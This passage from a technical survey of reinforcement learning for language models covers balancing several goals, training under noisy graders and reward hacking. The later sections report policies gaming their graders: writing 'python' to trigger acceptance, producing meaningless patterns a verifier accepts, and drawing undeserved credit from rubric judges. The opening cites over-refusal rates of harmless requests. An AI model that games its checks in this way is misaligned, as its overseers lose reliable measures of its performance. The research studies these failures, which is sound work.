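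Routing did not eliminate the conflict between safety and helpfulness. The main version of CGPO refused 4% of harmless requests, down from 16% before reinforcement learning, but safety violations rose from 3% to 5%. Another version cut violations to 1% but refused 24% of harmless requests. The tasks share parameters, so a conflict absent from each reward can return when the algorithm adds the tasks' updates together.

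### Averaging separately trained policies

An older alternative, known as rewarded soups, trains a separate policy for each goal and then averages their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k$$

Developers can try different weights without retraining. Xu and colleagues criticise the approach as expensive and unstable because it needs a full training run for every goal.

No training step includes both goals, so the policy's response to a conflict between them depends on how the parameters combine. If a policy's log-probabilities were linear in its parameters, apart from the rescaling that makes probabilities sum to one, averaging the parameters would give the rescaled geometric mean of the separate policies. As shown earlier, this policy is optimal for the averaged reward, which favours Q in the running example. Real networks are not linear, so averaging the parameters of two good policies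 is not guaranteed to give a good one.

### Conflicting gradients

Instead of adding rewards, an algorithm can compute a separate gradient for each goal and decide how to combine them. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means that a small step along one makes the other goal worse. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, use two rules for such conflicts. If the goals are equally important, the algorithm removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

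$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2, \qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

It then adds the results. If the first goal has priority, the algorithm keeps $g_1$ unchanged and adjusts only $g_2$. For a model with just two parameters and gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the rules give:

| Rule | Update | Effect on goal 1 | Effect on goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
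| Add the gradients | (1, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| Equal goals | (1, 2) | +2 | +1 |
| Goal 1 first | (2, 1) | +4 | −1 |

The effect on each goal is the dot product of the update with that goal's original gradient. Giving goal 1 priority fully protects its progress, but goal 2 can still get worse.

Conflict between the gradients was a small part of the problem in their experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless, and the two gradients pointed in broadly compatible directions for most of training. The larger gain came from a rule for compatible gradients, which partly evens out their lengths so that the longer one doesn't dominate.

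| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Length balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Conflict rule only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Neither | 5.193 | 6.695 |

No conflicts arose in the version with only the conflict rule, so it was effectively the same algorithm as the version with neither rule, and the small difference between their scores is noise.

In mathematics, where correctness had priority over length, the full method averaged 66.7% accuracy, compared with 59–61% for GRPO, GDPO and a related method, and its answers were longer. Its length signal compared only correct answers with one another, which is a form of gating, so the accuracy gap may not be due to the gradient rules alone. Lu and Jiang likewise found that goals can interfere even when their gradients do not strongly conflict, and the four gradient-based methods they tested did not reliably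 protect accuracy.

### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights also ignore how far each goal has progressed. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, point out that goals are learned at different speeds, so a goal the policy has nearly mastered can keep too much influence. Their method weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. *DVAO* (2026) also adapts weights to the variance of the rewards. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the room left for improvement instead:

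$$w_k' = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

where $s_k$ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose 95% of outputs pass a format check and 40% are correct. With equal starting weights and $\gamma = 1$, the second method gives format 8% of the weight and correctness 92%, while He and colleagues' method gives them 16% and 84%. A well-formatted but wrong output might have normalised scores of 1.5 for format and −0.8 for correctness. Equal weights would reinforce this output, but either adaptive method would discourage it. The goal that wins a conflict can therefore change during a run.

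The measured gains are modest. On tool calling, He and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over fixed weights. Correctness levelled off before format did in that task, so developers can't always tell in advance which goal will be slow. Wang and colleagues' method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per configuration. They note that it doesn't protect goals the policy has already mastered, and that a gap below the maximum score may be impossible to close. For example, if a checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, even a policy that always answers correctly will appear to have room for improvement.

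*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) shifts weight towards the task with the lowest reward. It has to track rewards rather than GRPO's advantages, which are zero both for a task the policy always fails and for one it always passes.

Lu and Jiang's method raises a goal's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tested, accuracy's share of the weight reached 74%. Final accuracy on mathematics rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The method helped most when a goal declined gradually enough for the weights to adjust, and it did not prevent the collapse in summary coverage.

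## How much random scoring error can training absorb?

Training can absorb a lot of random error. As long as a grader accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, the average update is smaller but still points in the right direction. Experiments mostly confirm this, although the accuracy lost at a given error rate varies widely between models. Mistakes that recur on the same questions do more harm than random mistakes at the same average rate.

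### How errors shrink the signal

Suppose a grader gives 1 to outputs it accepts and 0 to the rest. Let $a$ be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and $b$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A correct output then scores $1-b$ on average and a wrong one scores $a$. With $c = 1$ for a correct output and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

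$$\mathbb{E}[r\,|\,c] = a + (1-a-b)\,c$$

The first term is the same for every output, so subtracting the group mean removes it. What remains is the error-free signal multiplied by

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call this number Youden's index. A grader that flips one verdict in five has $a = b = 0.2$ and $J = 0.6$, so its average update is 60% of the normal size. At $J = 0$, the grader accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, and the average update is zero. When $J$ is negative, the grader accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

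$J$ differs from accuracy. If 90% of the policy's outputs are wrong, a grader that rejects everything is 90% accurate but has a $J$ of 0.

When the training system draws graders at random, $J$ is the average of the graders' values, because their acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs also average. Two graders with $J$ of 0.8 and −0.1 in equal shares give 0.35. Training still moves in the right direction, but at less than half the speed it would with the first grader alone. Learning would stop only if the second grader scored eight of every nine outputs. This averaging applies only if the choice of grader doesn't depend on the prompt. If the second grader scores all the geometry questions, $J$ is −0.1 for geometry, and the policy gets worse at it.

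Whether the policy reaches the same final accuracy depends on the KL penalty. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predict that any positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy if there is no penalty, and that $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as a perfect grader. With a KL penalty, the optimum from earlier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. A policy that starts at 50% accuracy, with a KL weight of 0.2, would reach 99% with a perfect grader but only 85% at $J = 0.35$, however long it trained. At the weight of 0.001 that DeepSeek used, the difference would be negligible.

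### What GRPO's standard deviation adds

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which errors change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the update is then multiplied by

$$J \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}$$

where the two $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the scores without and with errors. For the checker that flips one verdict in five, this factor is 0.6 on a question that the policy gets right half the time. It falls to 0.41 on questions that the policy gets right 10% or 90% of the time, and to 0.21 at 2%. On these questions nearly all the error-free scores are the same, so a few flips greatly increase their spread. Random errors therefore slow learning most on very hard and very easy questions.

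Dividing by the spread of scores within each group also makes the switching schedule matter. Suppose half the outputs are correct. One grader has error rates of 10% in both directions, and the other accepts every wrong output but only 90% of correct ones, so their $J$ values are again 0.8 and −0.1. In large groups, the average advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by 0.78 if the system draws a grader for each output, but by only 0.57 if it draws one for each group. When the second grader scores a whole group, it accepts about 95% of the outputs, so the spread is small and dividing by it magnifies the grader's mistakes.

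### Experiments with independent flips

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They flipped the verdicts of a test suite at chosen rates and measured the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Each result averages five runs of 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
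|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the formula predicts. The size of the changes fits the formula less well, since a $J$ of −0.1 did far more damage than a $J$ of 0.3 did good. Rad and colleagues suggest that part of the damage came from outputs that grew too long. The training software cut these off and scored them 0 even if they were on the way to a correct answer, which lowered $J$ further. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one.

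At $J = 0.3$, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this to their theory of late training, but that theory implies the opposite, that the policy should improve faster when the grader never rejects a correct output. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards explains the result better. If 12.8% of the policy's attempts at each problem are correct, then in groups of eight, the average advantage gap between correct and wrong outputs is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. The gaps are equal when the policy is right half the time, and the order reverses above that. False positives may therefore be more harmful only on hard problems, at least when errors are random.

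Real test suites can be lenient and still have a positive $J$. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on suites that accept some wrong programs but still separate right programs from wrong ones on average. As the formula predicts, training did not make the wrong programs more common in any family.

### Flips that hit a whole group

Errors can also affect all the outputs in a group together. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and inverted the rewards for a share of the questions. With rewards inverted for 40% of questions, which gives $J = 0.2$, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. Because the starting score was so low, part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

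Llama-3.1-8B was a clear exception in the same study, collapsing when 30% of questions were inverted even though $J$ was 0.4. The formula describes only the average update, so noise in individual updates could still destabilise a particular model.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared shared and separate flips directly. They trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, rewarding the share of tests passed. At an error rate of 10%, they flipped the results in four ways:

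| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All tests for the whole group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test for the whole group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All tests for one output | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| One test for one output | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Separate errors lowered performance by two to five points, while errors shared by a group had little effect. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

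All four methods change the average reward in the same way, so the difference comes from what happens inside a group. Inverting every score in a group exactly reverses the order of the outputs, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. At a flip rate $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

which is exactly $J$ times the original. Separate flips scramble the order. In a group of 16 with one correct output and right-or-wrong scores, the correct output's advantage is 4.13 above that of a wrong one. At an error rate of 10%, the average gap is 3.30 if whole groups flip but 2.43 if outputs flip separately, because wrongly accepted outputs share the credit and widen the spread.

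Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. At rates up to 20%, the score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without errors, and at 30% it was two points lower. These figures are imprecise, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40%, the best score in a run averaged 81.7%, compared with 90.0% without errors.

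At a 50% error rate, where $J$ is zero, the best score still averaged 59.9%, up from 48.7% before training, because one part of the reward was never flipped. Outputs without a properly marked block of code always lost 0.25 points, so the policy could learn the format even when the test results carried no information. Some of the improvement at lower error rates probably also came from learning the format.

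Results were similar on graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3 8B reached 60.0% without errors, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped, in one run each. Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but each flip applied to the whole group. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, so the experiment cannot show which kind of error does more harm.

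### Correcting the gradient

If developers know a grader's error rates, they can undo the shrinkage. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each score $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1-a-b}$$

whose average is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. They first tested this with artificial flips under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems and MATH a set of harder competition problems.

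| Model and test | $J$ | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

At the same $J$ of 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27. Part of the drop may come from the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi report that these runs omitted clipping, which normally limits how far one update can change an output's probability, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about six points.

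The correction helped in every row, but it only multiplies the advantage by a constant. Subtracting the mean leaves a corrected advantage of $(r_i - \bar{r})/J$. Developers would get the same update by multiplying the learning rate by $1/J$ and the KL weight by $J$. This rescaling may explain why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the version trained without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but a larger reward relative to the KL penalty would also be enough to explain the result. The correction magnifies the noise as much as the signal, so it cannot recover information that the errors destroyed.

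Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. They tested this on GSM8K with two real reward models, converting the scores to pass or fail and estimating the error rates from held-out answers. Accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other.

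They also ran the version in which the correction cancels. By their algebra, this is the same algorithm as uncorrected GRPO, yet it scored 72.8% with the first reward model, 3.7 points lower. They interpret this as evidence that the correction needs both parts. Because the two methods are equivalent, the difference more likely reflects variation between runs, and it is larger than either gain.

The largest improvement with a real reward model came under Dr. GRPO, where Llama-3.2-1B went from 52.5% to 59.2%. The same experiments also give a reason not to rely on an estimated $J$, since the reward model with the higher estimate (0.59, compared with 0.46) trained the worse policy for both language models. The researchers made half of the test answers incorrect by changing numbers in correct ones, and such errors may be easier for a reward model to detect than the errors a policy makes.

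Another correction, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to a 2025 study by Cai, Wang and colleagues, needs only the false-negative rate. Developers can estimate that rate during training by having a small verifier recheck about 10% of the outputs that a rule-based checker rejects. The correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives were artificial, but the gains with real verifiers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

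### Gains from random rewards

If $J$ is zero, the policy should learn nothing on average. Yet in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

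Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. If the limit on an increase is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while a word with a probability of 0.9 never does, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards raise and lower words' probabilities equally often, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare words, so training can strengthen the model's existing tendencies. For this model, those include reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

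A second group of researchers attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

The third explanation is that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards. Its supporters calculate that the clipping effect is too small to be a learning signal. They also report gains in models other than Qwen, which contamination of Qwen's training data would not explain.

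The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they do not settle the question. The contamination result raises the most serious doubt about the rest of this evidence, because many noise experiments train Qwen models and test them on MATH-500. A high score after noisy training may partly reflect what the model had learned before that training.

### Wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the view that training tolerates noise. Shao and colleagues had trained on answer keys made of the model's own wrong answers and reported large gains. Zhu and Kang checked those keys by hand and with two language models, one of them GPT-5 Pro, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had failed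 to recognise an equivalent form.

They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Even 10% wrong keys caused an average loss of 1.5 points across benchmarks, and the loss grew to 9.8 points with 100% wrong keys.

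Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected ones.

Separating random scoring errors from wrong answer keys removes most of the conflict with the random-flip experiments. Suppose half the answer keys are wrong, and on those questions 30% of the policy's wrong outputs match the key. The grader rejects every correct output on those questions, so $b = 1$, $a = 0.3$ and $J = -0.3$. On the other half $J$ is 1, so the average is 0.35, the same as for the two graders drawn at random earlier. But random drawing gives every question a $J$ of 0.35, whereas wrong keys train the policy towards a wrong answer on half the questions. As that answer becomes more common, $a$ rises and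 $J$ falls further. Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes are especially harmful because the model already produces those answers often.

This is also why corrections fail, since they rely on error rates for the whole dataset, which don't identify the questions with wrong keys. Zhu and Kang gave the method of Cai, Wang and colleagues the true error rate in a dataset with 50% wrong keys. Neither it nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

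Zhu and Kang object that random flips are unrealistic because real checkers are usually deterministic and repeat the same mistakes. Switching graders can make these mistakes behave more like random ones. If two answer keys are each wrong on a different half of the questions, and the system picks a key at random each time, then $J$ is 0.35 on every question in the example, so learning is slower but goes in the right direction on all of them. This works only if the graders make different mistakes, and it protects less against errors that the policy can learn to trigger, because those become more frequent during training.

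### Replacing wrong keys during training

A wrong answer key does direct harm only if the policy sometimes writes the answer it contains. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a key active. If a key is inactive, the policy never writes its answer, so every output scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong keys. The model averaged 24.8% on six benchmarks before training.

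| Wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, with replacement | Active | Active, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The model still improved by more than 11 points from just 80 usable problems when 90% of the keys were inactive, but it ended up worse than before training when 90% were active.

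The replacement columns show the effect of online label refinement, a method that uses the policy's own answers to repair the keys. It rests on the observation that, early in training, the policy improves on problems with wrong keys almost as fast as on the others. What it learns from correct keys carries over, because all problems share the same parameters. The method works in three steps:

1. For each problem, record the most common answer among the policy's outputs and the share of outputs that give it.
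2. After the first few passes through the data, check whether that share has been rising and whether the current most common answer is also the one that has led most often so far.
3. If both are true, use that answer as the key. Otherwise keep the original.

With 50% active keys, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct. Dropping either check lowered that figure by about 20 percentage points. The method can act on individual questions, unlike a correction based on average error rates, but it depends on the policy's most common answer being right. With 90% active keys, the most common answer was right too rarely, and replacement only brought the model back to about where it had started.

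## What happens when a grader's errors follow a pattern the policy can learn?

A grader that is almost always right can still ruin training if the policy can learn to produce the outputs the grader misjudges. Suppose a grader's only mistake is to accept any output that contains a certain phrase. At first the policy uses the phrase in 1% of its outputs, whether they are right or wrong, so the grader accepts 1% of wrong outputs. On a question the policy gets right 20% of the time, the grader accepts the 20% of outputs that are correct and another 0.8% that are wrong but contain the phrase. With a very weak KL penalty, the optimal policy writes only outputs the grader accepts, in their original proportions. It is right 96% of the time, but all its wrong outputs contain the phrase, so the grader now accepts 100% of them and $J$ has fallen from 0.99 to 0.

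The damage is much greater on a hard question. If the policy starts out right only 0.1% of the time, wrong outputs with the phrase outnumber correct ones by ten to one, and the optimal policy is wrong 91% of the time. Random errors at the same 1% rate would do almost no harm. The calculation treats each question separately, but the phrase is rewarded on every question while a correct answer is rewarded on only one, so the policy may learn the phrase more easily.

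### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues built errors of this kind into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for 500 steps, using a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions, with four outputs per question. The researchers knew every true answer, so they could track real accuracy alongside the reward.

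The results fall into three categories. Training is delayed if accuracy rises more slowly than with a perfect checker but ends up about as high. It plateaus if accuracy rises but levels off lower, and it collapses if accuracy eventually falls. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
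| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

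When the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the run without errors, so "delay" understates the effect. The plateaus may also look better than they are. Untrained Qwen got 53.3% of answers right when the researchers sampled its outputs less randomly, so part of its rise to 64–69% may have come only from training making its outputs less varied.

Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm when the policy could avoid the rejections. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a checker rejected every answer in one subject, the policy couldn't avoid the rejections and would learn nothing in that subject.

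Wrongly accepting answers is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them because it can remove the incentive to improve. When near misses counted as correct, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all the outputs in a group then scored 1, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

The outcomes were largely the same with three random seeds, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and two other training algorithms, but they depended on what the starting model tended to write. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect. It could already produce near misses, though, and accepting them made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the strictest, 0.01%. Errors can also interact. OLMo collapsed when the checker both accepted "Certainly" and rejected English, although neither error caused a collapse by itself.

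### Conditional advantage

The two trigger words led to different results because the policy learned a whole way of answering along with each word. It put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct working, but with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

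Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that output $y_i$ would get from a perfect checker. Suppose the policy gets every question right with probability $p$, and outputs containing the pattern are right with probability $q$. In large groups the formula becomes

$$C(t) = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

so $C$ is positive if outputs with the pattern are better than average and negative if they are worse. At a success rate of 20%, a $C$ of 0.27 means that outputs with the pattern are right 31% of the time, and a $C$ of −0.13 means that they are right 15% of the time.

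To test the measure, the team took three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained OLMo model's outputs. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any output containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | $C$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
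| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive $C$ spreads even if it starts out rare, because the checker rewards both the phrase and the correct answers that tend to accompany it. The policy can still do sums correctly while using the phrase, but it stops improving once every output contains it. A common phrase with a negative $C$ pulls the policy towards bad answers. With one such phrase, "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase with a negative $C$ tends to disappear, since the policy gets more of its reward from correct answers that don't contain it.

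Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy in these experiments follows $C$ multiplied by the phrase's initial frequency. The four runs don't fit that rule. The product is 0.033 for "to the result", which plateaued, −0.008 for "let me verify", which did almost no harm, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which collapsed. Developers have to consider the sign of $C$ and the frequency separately. They also need a trusted grader to calculate $C$, and they need to know which pattern to look for.

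In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions. They added a bonus to the rubric judge's score whenever an output contained a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, good wishes or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and question type, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, it probably wrote the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

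The policy found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the strength of this association and the step at which the feature began to spread was −0.83. But the features that took longest to spread did the most damage. Self-praise was the last to spread on both sets of questions. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, rewarding it lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. This fits the arithmetic results, where patterns associated with bad answers were less likely to spread but more harmful when they did.

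### Smaller errors that do more harm

Egashira and colleagues also tried a stricter checker that accepted near misses only above the true answer or only below it, rather than on both sides. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but accuracy ended up lower, particularly for OLMo.

The likely reason is that the one-sided checker moved the best target. If the true answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small mistakes is safest aiming for 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, which is wrong. The researchers also suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the policy to over- or underestimate. The one-sided checker did more harm, but a developer who compared the two before training would have found that it made fewer errors.

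Making an error less reliable did help. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but partly recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word and training was nearly normal. This makes sense if training favors the strategy with the higher average reward, since Qwen can learn to get about 86% of the sums right and the trick works only 80% of the time. Switching graders can have the same effect. When a perfect checker graded every second step, the "python" error no longer caused a collapse.

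### Incomplete tests for code

Researchers designed the errors in these experiments. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* instead examined errors that already existed in the MBPP programming benchmark, which has only about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass. The study compared these tests with a replacement set of about 105 per task. It preregistered its main predictions and analyses, fixing them before the data existed.

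The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B five times with each set of tests, for 400 steps each time, on the same 250 tasks. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. Some difference would be expected even for identical programs, because the original tests are easier to pass. The study then used the larger test set to grade both groups on new tasks. The models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower.

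Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the larger set barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The tasks with this problem could also be predicted before training. A ranking of tasks based on 16 sampled programs per task had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking during training.

The missing tests could have done a lot of harm, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, so training reinforced only wrong programs. But a wrong program that passes one task's tests is of little use on another task, unlike a phrase such as "Certainly", which works everywhere. Even on the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one.

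The larger test set also had errors. A check of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or their inputs. The raw count therefore overstates the harm from false positives.

Longer runs of 800 steps on two other small models also showed no growth in the share of bad programs, although the data for one of them can't rule out a moderate increase. The study covers only short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger policies might still find tricks that work across many test suites.

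### Model-based verifiers and rubric judges

Language models used as graders are more likely to have weaknesses that a policy can exploit on many prompts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* fine-tuned a small verifier to recognise correct mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share it recognised from 49% to 62% and made its positive verdicts more accurate. But the policy trained with it peaked at an average of 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original verifier. The policy had learned to write meaningless patterns that the fine-tuned verifier accepted. Another verifier, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no such problem in training.

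Whether a policy finds a weakness can depend on luck. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a policy ten times on mathematics problems with the same judge. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the policy began submitting outputs with no answer.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed this process in rubric judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same outputs. Before training, GPT-4o mini gave credit that the panel's majority refused on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B did so on 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

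Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

These percentages exaggerate how often the judge was wrong overall. A criterion that has just changed from failed to passed is more likely than most to be a misjudgement, even if the policy has neither improved nor found a way to exploit the judge. Once real improvement slows, misjudgements also make up a larger share of the new passes. The scores are better evidence. GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with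 GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, but two larger policies trained on medical questions with GPT-4o mini showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria.

Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, assumed that an output had stated something it only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the mix of error types barely changed during training. As with the code tests, the policy seems to have benefited from existing types of error without finding new ones. Here, though, the errors became more frequent, perhaps because mentioning many relevant points can earn undeserved credit on almost any question.

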